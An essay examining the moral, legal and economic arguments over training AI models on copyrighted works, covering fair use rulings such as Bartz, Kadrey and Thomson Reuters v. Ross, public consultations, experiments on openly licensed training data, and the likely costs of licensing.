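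Lemley calls the belief that creators should keep their rights whatever the net benefit "faith-based IP". He argues that thirty years of research have shown intellectual property to help in some industries and not clearly in others. He says that someone who got such results about any other regulation, or about a medical treatment, would reconsider it. He also thinks that "I made it, so I own it" can't settle disputes in which both sides have made something, such as a novelist and a fan who retells the novel. It also doesn't explain why the first person to say something should own it rather than the last. He makes the same complaint about people who insist that "information wants to be free".

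Merges (2017), in *Against Utilitarian Fundamentalism*, replied that there are many paths to the truth, and that Lemley had chosen one and then accused people on the others of being exclusionary. C-IP2, an intellectual property centre at George Mason University, sided with Merges and called Lemley's position hypocritical. The legal theorist Larry Solum raised a more basic objection, that it matters whether consequentialism is true, according to *Lemley on Faith-Based IP* (2015), a post on the law blog Written Description. Consequentialism is the theory that only outcomes make acts or rules right.

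Solum's objection is good. Research can show how many operas a copyright law produced, but not whether listeners' gains justify overriding a composer's refusal. The principle that lawmakers should do the most good is itself a moral premise that data can't confirm. Lemley has a stronger case when he makes the narrower complaint that a moral right to one's creations comes without boundaries. The dispute over AI training is about boundaries, and appealing to many paths doesn't establish where they lie.

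Lemley does let fairness count in assessing welfare if people create more when they expect fair treatment, which researchers can test. Peukert cites evidence from this kind of test, in which creators cut their output after learning that developers train on their work.

### Settled rules

Another argument for leaving copyright alone is that people plan around it. A novelist may spend three years on a book, and a publisher may pay an advance, because both expect the law to stay as it is. If lawmakers reopened copyright whenever someone found a valuable new use for old works, owners would lose their rights just when those rights became worth having. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that a single act of justice may harm the public even though "the whole plan or scheme" benefits everyone. Waldron, who cites Hume, observes that stressing a right's usefulness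 can weaken people's sense that it is a right at all.

The argument from reliance is about consequences, and someone who accepts it can still ask which rule to settle on. A transport authority may choose a speed limit by its effect on accidents, and the police can then enforce it without recalculating that effect for each car. A legislature could likewise choose a copyright rule for its effects and leave it alone for decades. Reliance is a reason to change rules rarely, with notice, and perhaps only for new works.

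Copyright hasn't been especially settled either. Lemley notes that recent decades have brought longer terms, wider scope and heavier penalties. When Congress extended copyright in 1998, it also upset the plans of publishers who had expected to be free to print books from 1923 the following year.

It is hard to say exactly what authors relied on in the case of AI training. A novelist who published in 2005 could count on the general rule that companies need permission to copy whole books for profit, though not on training fees, which nobody was offering. A general right is valuable partly because it covers uses nobody foresaw, as novelists discovered when film studios began to buy their stories. Developers who train in Japan have likewise relied on its copyright exception since 2018, so suddenly repealing it would be unfair to them too.

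### A reader, a buyer and a pirate

The arguments lead to different conclusions about a person who learns a style by reading, a firm that trains on books it has bought, and a firm that trains on pirated books.

| Ground of complaint | Person learns a style | Firm trains on bought books | Firm trains on pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | None | Arguable: the firm paid for one copy and made more | Strong: the author received nothing |
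| Personality | Some, if style is part of the self | Weak, unless outputs misuse the work | Same as for bought books |
| Consent | None: reading needs no permission | Strong, if a sale for reading excludes training | Strong |
| Fair return | None beyond the price | Arguable: the gain may far exceed the price | Strong |
| Reliance | None: authors expect it | Unclear, because the law was unsettled | Strong |

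Almost everyone agrees that a reader who learns from a writer's style does nothing wrong. This is a problem for the argument that copyright is justified by a creator's personal tie to the work. A writer's style is often more personal than any one sentence, yet the law lets everyone use it. Anyone who defends copyright on this basis must either support restricting human learning or accept that a personal tie to something doesn't give a person exclusive control over it.

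Whether a firm may train on books it has bought depends on what it paid for. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) recounts how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained printed books and destroyed them in scanning. The publishers had set their prices for human readers, but a publisher can't charge a restaurant more for a cookbook than it charges a home cook, however much the restaurant earns from the recipes. Unlike the restaurant, the AI firm makes extra copies. This matters a good deal in law but less morally, because a firm that could train without storing a copy would gain as much from the authors and compete with them just as hard.

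Using pirated books is wrong on nearly every argument, but the wrong is done before training starts. The firm would owe authors the same price for their books if its staff had downloaded them only to read. If it later paid for every copy, the complaint about authors' labour would be no stronger than the one against a firm that bought its books. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a US judge similarly accepted the training but not the pirated library. Piracy is therefore a reason to fault particular developers, but it has little bearing on whether authors should control training.

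### Whether an exemption favours machines over people

Atkinson (2025), in *Unfair Learning*, argues that every reason for excusing AI companies' copying applies at least as well to copying by people. If a company may download any novel, film or song because it copies in order to learn, a student could claim the same right, and hardly anyone would need to pay for a work again. Excusing only the company would give machines a privilege that the law denies to people. Atkinson limits the argument to large for-profit developers and allows that some uses may be fair. He criticises Lemley, among others, who co-wrote an article with Bryan Casey supporting broad freedom to train AI.

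The argument is convincing about access, because a company that needn't buy the books it uses is better off than a student who must. It is less convincing about requiring the company to pay again to train on books it has bought, or to pay to train on web pages that anyone can read free. The student pays nothing extra to learn from either, so a company that must buy a training licence faces a stricter rule.

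There may be good reasons to restrict AI training more strictly than human reading. Atkinson points out that legislators wrote copyright law for people who read slowly and forget most of what they read. Even an ambitious reader can finish only a couple of novels a day, while a developer can run thousands through a model, which may later reproduce passages word for word. Banning human learning would also mean policing people's minds, while limiting what a company feeds into its software would not. So readers' freedom to learn from books doesn't automatically extend to companies, but these differences don't show that a company does wrong by training on books. Speed and scale matter mainly because they increase competition for authors, and how much harm that does is a question about effects.

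### What people say about consent

Loakman and Lin asked whether AI companies should be able to train on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90 per cent were opposed and 4 per cent in favour. Among practitioners (AI academics and industry professionals), 64 per cent were opposed and 31 per cent in favour. The practitioners' opposition is more surprising, since they may gain from cheap data.

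The samples were small (212 members of the public and 76 practitioners) and self-selected. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents in 2025 through university email lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people answer one another's questionnaires. Most lived in Europe, and 30 per cent of the public group worked in technology. The public group also seems gloomier about AI than the wider population. Only 10 per cent viewed AI's long-term impact favourably, against 17 per cent in a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults, although differences in country and wording may explain part of the gap.

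The question's wording also limits what the result shows. It gave social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples and didn't mention copyright or payment, so some respondents may have been thinking of their privacy rather than authors' rights.

The British consultation on AI and copyright drew far more people but was even less representative. According to the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Statement of Progress* (2025), 88 per cent of the 10,112 people and organisations who used the online form wanted to require licences in all cases. Another 7 per cent wanted no change, 3 per cent backed the government's proposal of an exception with opt-out, and 0.5 per cent backed an exception without one. Just under a third of all responses, including those sent by email, followed campaign groups' templates. The templates don't explain the result, because even if all of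 them came through the online form and favoured licences, about four in five of the remaining online responses did too. The larger distortion comes from who chose to reply. Most respondents came from the creative industries, while most technology firms that replied preferred one of the exceptions.

Public opinion can't prove that authors are entitled to control training. Even if everyone in Britain agreed that they were, we would still have to answer Waldron's question about why other people should bear the duty. Opinion is better evidence of what people expected when they published their work, which matters to the argument from reliance, and of how much resentment a rule would cause, which even a strict welfare economist should count against the rule.

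Neither exercise had people choose between permission and payment. Some people who oppose training without consent may only want to be paid and would accept a statutory licence, but those who want a veto would not.

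## Whether existing law already weighs public benefit, and who should do the weighing

Copyright needs no special re-evaluation if judges already consider its effect on the public, and in the United States they do to some extent. The Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights "for limited Times" in order to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". The Supreme Court reads this clause to mean that copyright pays authors in order to benefit the public. In 1975 it added that when new technology makes the wording of the Copyright Act ambiguous, judges must read the Act in light of that purpose.

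Judges have the most room to weigh public benefit in fair use cases. When Congress wrote the four factors into the statute in 1976, the House committee wrote that it did not want to freeze the doctrine during rapid technological change. The Supreme Court used that freedom in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Oracle's Java programming system so that programmers who knew Java could write Android applications, and the Court held the copying fair. Under the fourth factor, the effect on the market, the Court considered the public benefits of the copying as well as Oracle's loss. It asked whether those benefits related to copyright's concern with new creative expression, and how important they were compared with the money the owner would probably lose.

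The public-benefit test in *Google v. Oracle* is narrower than net social benefit, and the Court did not quantify the benefits or the harms. An economist would count the hour that a chatbot saves someone on a tax return, but a judge following that test has reason to ignore it. A judge also rules only on the works in the case and can find their use only fair or infringing. A judge who thinks developers should be free to train without permission but pay every author a modest fee cannot set up such a scheme.

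### Two rulings in one week

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco applied the fair use test to language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found training on books "spectacularly" transformative. The writers suing Anthropic argued that its models would lead to many competing books. Alsup replied that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which could also produce an explosion of competing works.

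Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He wrote that a single person using a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time, which a schoolchild can't do. Thirteen authors, mostly novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate sites and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative, but he considered market harm more important than the purpose of the copying.

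Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the authors' market. First, Llama might reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get more than about 50 words from any of them, even with prompts designed to extract training text. Second, the authors might lose licence fees for training. He refused to count those because every owner can claim to have lost the fee for the very use in dispute, so counting it would decide every case for the owner. Third, AI-made works might crowd out human ones of the same kind without copying their text, which is known as market dilution. He expected this to hurt romance novels, gardening guides and news articles more than the books of famous authors, and thought it would often decide such cases against the developer.

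The thirteen authors who sued Meta had barely mentioned the argument that Llama could hurt their sales by writing competing books, so it didn't decide the case. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after Llama 3 came out, and they offered no figures in reply. Judge Chhabria listed the questions they had left unanswered: whether Llama could write competing books, whether such books competed with theirs, how many sales this cost them, and how much smaller the loss would be if Meta had not trained on copyrighted books. He ruled for Meta while admitting that the result might be in "significant tension with reality". The ruling binds only those thirteen authors.

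Chhabria gave public benefit little weight. He set aside Llama's help with tax returns, counted its help with creative writing and software, and found that the benefits slightly favoured Meta.

Meta had also argued that a ruling against it would badly damage the public interest. Chhabria called the idea that such rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". A developer that loses on fair use can keep training if it buys licences, and Meta expected generative AI to bring in $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but the company found that authors usually held the training rights, that no organisation licensed them collectively, and that only one publisher would propose a price. Chhabria expected publishers to acquire the rights once developers had to pay for them. That is plausible for books from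 large publishers but much less so for millions of web pages and forum posts.

### The Copyright Office, the appeal court and the Justice Department

The Copyright Office had accepted a dilution theory a month earlier, in its May 2025 report on AI training. It acknowledged that this was uncharted territory but noted that the statute refers to any "effect" on the market. Unlike Chhabria, it would count lost licence fees wherever a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. It found strong claims to public benefit on both sides.

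*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is the first of these disputes to reach an appeal court. Ross, a start-up, trained a search tool for lawyers on thousands of headnotes (short summaries of points of law in judgments) from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The trial judge, Bibas (2025), reversed his earlier view and rejected the fair use defence. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, and thought it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train AI itself.

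On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed his ruling. The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and made a point of adding that it did not concern generative AI. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had said the case also differed from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because legal summaries are not very creative and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied from. But a chatbot that answers legal questions may compete with Westlaw just as directly, so whether a tool generates text is a poor guide to whether it replaces its sources. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, drew a similar lesson for the Copyright Alliance, which represents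 rights holders.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling from the other side, partly over merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. According to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026), the full court refused on 2 December to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

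The Trump administration has sided with developers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, argues that training a language model on text is fair use. It considers OpenAI's uses of the text separately, as an appeal court did when it approved Google's scanning of books. It argues that training shows nothing to the public and so does not replace the original works, and that if a chatbot later prints a Times article, a court can deal with that output separately. It adds that licence fees would leave the field to the largest technology companies and mostly benefit established media.

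The filing appears to be the government's first intervention in these cases, and it is only advice, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The Times wants the judge to follow the Supreme Court and the federal appeal court in New York instead of the recent trial rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). That may not help the Times much, since the government relies heavily on the New York appeal court's Google decision. The case was still pending in November.

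| Who weighed | Sales lost to AI works that copy nothing | Lost fees for training |
|---|---|---|
| Bibas, *Ross*, February 2025 | Did not arise | Counted |
| Copyright Office, May 2025 | Counted | Counted where a market exists or is likely |
| Alsup, *Bartz*, June 2025 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Chhabria, *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Counted if proved | Not counted |
| Justice Department, September 2026 | Not counted | Not treated as a harm |

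### Whether dilution is a harm that copyright addresses

The government's main objection to dilution is that nobody owns a genre, so a thriller that resembles another only in being a thriller does no harm that copyright recognises. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The government argued that, on Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway damages for every piece she later published.

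Chhabria's theory doesn't make the AI-written thriller itself unlawful. The developer copied whole thrillers to train its model, and that copying is unlawful unless a judge finds it was fair use. Lost sales matter only to that finding. Didion copied Hemingway too, but a judge would excuse her because one writer learning from another could not flood the market.

The argument that training and output are separate uses is weaker. The government's lawyers treated harm from future outputs as irrelevant to training, but counted the stories, songs and film scripts that people make with the models as benefits of training. Those benefits also come from outputs, so it would be consistent to count both the harm and the benefits, or neither. The lawyers can still rely on the argument about genre, which doesn't depend on separating training from output.

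Much of the legal argument depends on what a model takes from a book. In two older cases, companies copied a games console's code to learn how to make compatible products, and the courts accepted the resulting competition because the companies had used only the functional parts. The Justice Department likewise describes training as learning statistical patterns in text. Chhabria replied that those patterns concern word choice, word order and syntax, which are how authors express themselves. He pointed out that Google's book search would have worked equally well on books full of gibberish, whereas a language model needs good writing. His argument is stronger, although much of what a model learns from good writing, such as grammar and facts, belongs to no author.

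Even a judge who accepts the market dilution theory must ask how much of the dilution the copying caused. If a model trained only on old and licensed books could write romance novels nearly as well, then copying other books caused little of the harm. Mass Law Blog finds no basis for the theory in the statute or earlier cases, and stresses that future plaintiffs will need a lot of evidence.

Dilution also doesn't necessarily reduce total welfare, because society loses only if the lost income leads people to write fewer books worth having. Chhabria assumed it would, but musicians kept producing after file sharing cut their revenue. Judges applying a net-benefit standard would need evidence about new works as well as lost sales.

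### Courts, legislatures and agencies

Courts can adapt quickly in principle, because a judge can apply fair use to a technology nobody had imagined in 1976, but in practice they move slowly. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross had been out of business for more than five years when the appeal court ruled. Judges also depend on what the parties bring them. In the New York case, the plaintiffs withdrew a study after their lawyers failed to disclose that they funded it, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Still, a trial ruling doesn't bind the next judge, so Chhabria could publicly correct what he saw as Alsup's mistake within two days, whereas a bad statute can last for decades.

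A legislature can consider people who aren't part of any lawsuit, set a payment, and limit a rule to works published after a certain date. It can also extend copyright for books that already exist, as Congress did in 1998. Publishers and studios had much to gain from that law, while each reader lost too little to organise against it. Lobbying on AI is less one-sided because technology companies are at least as rich as publishers, but readers and unpublished authors have no comparable representation. Statutes can also become outdated quickly, as the EU's data mining exception did once chatbots appeared.

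An agency can study the whole market without waiting for a lawsuit, as the Copyright Office did, but the Office's report is not binding. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and the Justice Department relied on that decision when it urged the New York court to give the report no weight. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office when it released the report, was removed within days and is challenging her removal. The Justice Department is hardly neutral either, since its filing opens with the national interest in a dominant AI industry.

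### Systems where judges cannot weigh

In much of Europe, judges cannot apply a general fair use defence. EU law lists the permitted exceptions, and in a 2019 case over a two-second sample of a Kraftwerk recording, the EU's highest court held that member states may not add to the list. British law also limits its exceptions to named purposes. If a company trained a commercial model in London and no exception covered the copying, a judge would have to rule against the company even if it proved that the public benefit far exceeded the authors' losses.

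Judges in these systems do some weighing when they interpret the law. Szpunar and his critics read the same words in the 2019 directive and disagreed about whether training counts as mining. Japan's rule depends on whether a use unreasonably prejudices the owner, which invites a limited version of the fourth factor in American fair use. But a British or European judge who finds that an exception clearly applies, or clearly doesn't, can't reverse that result because of its effects. People in those countries who want the law to take account of AI's benefits or harms have to persuade a legislature. The advantage is that developers and authors can more often learn the rule before they act.

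### The case against rewriting the law, and the case for a new statute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, supported Ross in its appeal and filed a brief in the OpenAI case on 30 October 2026. *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026) explains the group's concern that these lawsuits will affect not only authors and technology companies but also researchers, artists, journalists and people with disabilities who are not in court. The same fair use doctrine applies to everyone, so if a judge narrows it to restrain OpenAI, lawyers can cite the ruling against a library that scans books for blind readers or a scholar who searches a million novels for changes in language.

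*ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, adds a reason to doubt that stronger copyright would help creators. Lawsuits are expensive, and publishers and other intermediaries may keep any money they win. The essay mentions taxes and culture funds as other ways to pay creators.

The EFF's argument is persuasive against narrowing fair use in court. It is weaker against a separate statute on generative training, which could leave libraries and scholars unaffected. Supporters of such a statute can point to the obstacles that Meta met. A legislature could create the missing organisation to license books collectively, or follow India's proposal and let developers train without permission at a fixed rate. The Trump administration has encouraged Congress to consider licensing frameworks or collective rights systems, though it wants Congress not to decide when developers need a licence.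 Its lawyers told the New York court that elected representatives should make any wholesale change to copyright. They were arguing that judges should reject dilution, but authors could make the same argument about a new freedom to copy millions of books.

Waiting for the courts also affects what Congress can do later, because both sides have more reason to compromise while neither knows who will win. If the Supreme Court holds that training is fair use, developers will have little reason to accept a statute that makes them pay. If it holds the opposite, rights holders will have little reason to give up their veto for a fixed fee.

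## Whether restricting AI training would slow useful tools

Developers' main practical argument for free training is that restrictions would hold back useful tools. The UK government cites developers who told a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 that nobody could build the leading models of the day without copyrighted works. OpenAI wrote to the White House that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) quote that letter and doubt that paying creators fairly would slow innovation much, given how much money is going into AI.

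Restricting AI training would slow useful tools only if models need copyrighted works that developers can't replace with free ones, and licences for those works are too expensive or too hard to arrange. The restriction must also affect the tools people use, which it may not if developers can train abroad and sell the finished models at home. Even then, it may hold back new developers and leave the largest companies' products much as they were. "Slow" could mean that tools arrive later, cost more or work less well.

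### How much models depend on copyrighted works

The strictest rule would leave developers with only works that are out of copyright or that their owners have released for anyone to reuse. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including old books, scientific papers, government documents, open-source code and Wikipedia. They used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters each, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. On more than half of the standard tests, the first model beat models of the same size and training budget that were trained on unlicensed text, including Meta's Llama 1. The second was competitive with Llama 2.

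Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023. The newer Qwen3 8B did better than either open-text model on most of the tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Kandpal and colleagues point out that models with such different training budgets can't be compared fairly. To reach two trillion tokens, they had to use the same mixture of text twice, repeating some sources up to 16 times. Open text seems about as good as scraped text for the same number of tokens, but there may not be enough of it to train a leading model.

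The models were particularly good at code, because programmers have long released software under open licences. They fell behind on tests of everyday common sense, which depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport. Few people release this kind of writing under an open licence. A strict rule would therefore probably do less harm to a coding assistant than to a general household helper.

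Other languages have far less open text than English. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) gathered every openly licensed German source they trusted for *The German Commons* and got about 155 billion tokens, compared with roughly two trillion in the largest English collection. Almost half of the German text comes from newspapers, mostly from archives dating back as far as 1671, and another third comes from old books. A model trained only on this text would learn little about present-day Germany.

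A milder rule, like the EU's exception with opt-out, removes only the works whose owners have objected. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large collection of educational web pages and deleted every page from sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8 per cent of the tokens. They then trained two identical small models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the reduced collection and one on the full collection. Across ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the reduced collection averaged 42.8 per cent and the other 42.5 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful. When they also deleted the pages of 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6 per cent.

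Much of the newspapers' text survived the deletion, so this result doesn't show that newspapers are worthless for training. Other sites reprint their articles and don't always block crawlers. Before the filter, 0.354 per cent of the pages shared a long passage with the New York Times. Afterwards 0.267 per cent still did, about three-quarters of the original share. A developer who honours every opt-out may still train on much of what publishers meant to withhold.

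Fan and colleagues did find a loss in medicine, where the sites that block crawlers had supplied about ten times as much text as the news sites that do. In a model that had trained for longer, restoring the medical pages raised scores from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 per cent on claims about health and science.

The Swiss model family Apertus, whose largest model has 70 billion parameters, used the same kind of filter at a much larger scale. It shows that a public project can build a large model while honouring opt-outs, but not how much the opt-outs affected performance, because there was no comparison model trained on the unfiltered text. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers applied opt-outs retroactively, removing pages from sites that now refuse AI crawlers even if those sites allowed them earlier. The loss of text was greater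 in English than in other languages. Neither Swiss experiment tests a licensing market, because both kept copyrighted pages from sites that had not objected, which make up most of the web.

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tried to measure how much books, which are at the centre of the American lawsuits, add to commercial models. It tested models on passages from 12,916 books, about half of them in the pirated Books3 collection, with a character's name blanked out. Models might do better on books in the collection for other reasons, such as fame, so the study used the fact that Books3 covered some publication years much more fully than others, which had little to do with the books themselves. Being in Books3 raised accuracy by 21 to 23 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and by 7 to 9 per cent for the Claude and Gemini models and the larger Llama model. The gain was greater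 for less popular books, probably because the web is full of summaries and quotations of famous ones.

*Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a reply on the legal scholar Matthew Sag's website, calls the result an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The point about narrowness is fair, and Jia and Nagaraj concede it. Few people use a chatbot to name characters in obscure novels, and a model that fails at this may still write a good letter. But the test is reasonable for a tool that answers questions about particular books.

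Developers also fine-tune finished models, which means training them further for a single job. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment had raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Only 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles had licences that clearly allowed any reuse. Training on those alone cut accuracy by 1.2 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 2.1). The model trained on everything got 5.9 per cent of questions wrong, so the restricted one made about a fifth more mistakes. The version that Li released still got 92.7 per cent right, against 87.5 per cent for a general model about eight times its size.

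Li measured only the effect of removing articles from fine-tuning. The base model's developer has not published its original training data, which may include the same articles, so removing them from all training could reduce performance more.

The experiments that removed data and retrained all used small models. These have little room for rare facts, so they gain little from the works that contain them and are a poor guide to how much the leading models gain. Jia and Nagaraj found a benefit from Books3 in the Llama model with 70 billion parameters but not in the one with 8 billion. Fan and colleagues warn that larger models memorise more, and that their own models were too weak to test scientific reasoning. Losses that do not show up at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore appear at a thousand times that size.

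Large commercial developers may cope better, partly because they increasingly use their own internal data and synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which compares models across the EU's languages and several others, found that the skill of openly downloadable models in a language rose strongly with the amount of crawled text in it. Two commercial models, however, did as well in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. Their developers evidently have some substitute for public web pages, whether licensed text, paid writers or better ways of carrying over what a model learned in English. A strict rule might still restrict synthetic data, because the models that write it usually learned from unlicensed works. Kandpal and colleagues left it out of their collection for that reason.

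The claim that leading models would be impossible without copyrighted works is probably true if it includes all copyrighted works, since even open-source code is copyrighted. It is much weaker if it includes only works whose owners object to their use in training. Losing those works would probably hurt models most on medicine, obscure books and smaller languages, but nobody has measured the effect on a leading model.

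### What licences would cost

The UK government compares worldwide sales of training data in 2024, about £2.2 billion, with total investment in AI that year, £197 billion. Data sales were therefore equal to about 1 per cent of investment. Developers have been paying little for data because they took most of it for free, so we can't tell from these figures what they would pay if they needed permission for everything. If data spending rose tenfold, it would equal about a tenth of investment.

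Microsoft's agreement with HarperCollins reportedly pays authors $2,500 per book, and hundreds of authors have accepted. At that rate, licensing 195,000 books, about as many as the Books3 dataset holds, would cost $488 million, not counting the publishers' share. Reddit reportedly receives $60 million a year for access to its users' posts.

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement covered roughly half a million books, or about $3,000 each. That is close to the HarperCollins price, but this may be a coincidence, because Anthropic was paying for past downloads under threat of damages of up to $150,000 a work, and it got no licence for future training.

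The settlement is better evidence of what a developer can afford. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when it agreed to settle, and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to a company filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The table compares the possible bills with those two figures. The last row applies the HarperCollins price to all the text used to train Meta's Llama 3, more than 15 trillion tokens, assuming about 100,000 tokens per book.

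| Bill | Amount | Compared with Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Compared with the same quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195,000 books at $2,500 each | $488 million | 35% | 3% |
| The 2025 settlement | $1.5 billion | 107% | 9% |
| All of Llama 3's training text at the same price per token | $375 billion | 268 times | 22 times |

Anthropic's settlement was worth more than three months' revenue when the company agreed to it, and about eight days' revenue a year later. A company with patient investors could bear that cost, and it didn't stop Anthropic from growing. Nobody would ask book prices for most forum posts, but no company could pay them for the whole web, so licensing can work only if ordinary web text is extremely cheap.

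Licensing text page by page would be expensive even if the text itself were cheap. Llama 3's training text would fill about 15 billion pages of 1,000 tokens. If finding the owner and agreeing on terms cost a dollar per page, the developer would spend $15 billion before paying anyone for the text. Gienapp and colleagues consider it infeasible to get consent across the web, partly because it is hard to establish where a page's content came from. The UK government says there is no common standard for identifying an online work, its owner and the permission it requires.

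Free licences can also make material harder to use for AI training. Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who reuses its text to give credit and to share the result on the same terms. When Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, how an AI developer could comply, it replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough. Bommarito and colleagues left Wikipedia out of their collection, while Kandpal and colleagues included it in theirs.

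The small number of licences developers have bought doesn't show that licensing is unworkable. According to The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025), which draws on Meta messages disclosed in court, a researcher called one possible deal "unreasonably expensive" and a manager complained that sellers took four weeks or more to deliver data. But a director of engineering wrote that if Meta licensed even one book, it would find it harder to rely on fair use. A company with that concern has a reason to refuse even a good offer, so its failure to reach agreements is weak evidence that licences cost too much.

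An organisation that licenses works on behalf of many owners could remove most of the search costs, as collecting societies already do for songs on the radio. But creators disagree about the terms. The Council of Music Makers, a British body, told the government that consent should be "explicit, specific and meaningful", and that nobody should infer it from general terms in old contracts. Asking each member for permission would lose much of the saving. The conflict between efficiency and consent is greatest for creators who object to AI altogether, since an efficient system has to assume something about what they want.

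Whether licensing is practical depends on the kind of work. For books, news, recorded music and stock pictures, publishers and agencies own the rights or can gather them, and a large developer could probably afford the fees. For scattered pages by millions of private people, the realistic choices are a copyright exception, with or without an opt-out, or a statutory licence. Platforms such as Reddit can sell their users' posts in bulk, which makes the text easier to buy but gives the people who wrote it no say.

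### What happens when one country restricts training

Britain is a useful test because its law already requires a licence for most commercial training, and no known leading model was trained there. People in Britain can still use the same chatbots as Americans, since developers train abroad and can generally bring finished models into the country. The share of British firms using some form of AI rose from 16 to 25 per cent during 2025, with no change in copyright law. About 1 per cent of firms told the Office for National Statistics that the risk of copyright claims was preventing or delaying their use of AI. In another survey, commissioned by Microsoft, 39 per cent of firms that already mine data named legal risks as an obstacle to using more AI, but the results don't show how much of this concern was about copyright.

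The effect on developers inside Britain may be greater. UK-based companies produced about 11 per cent of the world's "notable" models between 2010 and 2014, about 3 per cent between 2020 and 2024, and none in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. The UK government thinks copyright law is probably an obstacle but says the cost of energy and the supply of computing power may also explain the decline.

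The timing is another reason to be cautious about blaming copyright for the decline. Britain loosened its copyright law slightly in 2014, when the research exception came into force, and has not tightened it since. If copyright contributed, it must be because an old rule mattered more once models needed far more text. That is plausible, but energy and computing also began to matter more in those years.

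About one in three British AI start-ups is reportedly considering a move abroad. More than a quarter of them cite better funding or a larger market, and more than a tenth cite regulation, which covers much besides copyright. The British AI industry more than doubled its output between 2023 and 2024, to £12 billion. About £2 billion of that came from developing leading models, because companies can keep their engineers in London while running the computers elsewhere. A restriction on copying can therefore drive training abroad while most of the jobs stay in Britain.

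Comparisons between countries support the developers a little more. The UK government cites work by Peukert that links broader copyright exceptions to more AI patents and more new AI organisations. It also cites a 2017 study in which technology and hardware firms in countries with fair use spent 5.25 per cent more on research. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that largely supports an exception for data mining, found higher AI investment in countries with flexible copyright rules, but it doesn't claim that the rules caused the investment.

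These correlations have two weaknesses. A country with a large technology industry is more likely to pass laws that suit that industry, so the industry may have led to the exception rather than the reverse. The comparisons also measure where developers work, while users are affected by how much developers build worldwide. If a developer moves from Germany to Singapore and builds the same model there, Singapore gains and Germany loses, but nobody waits longer for the tool.

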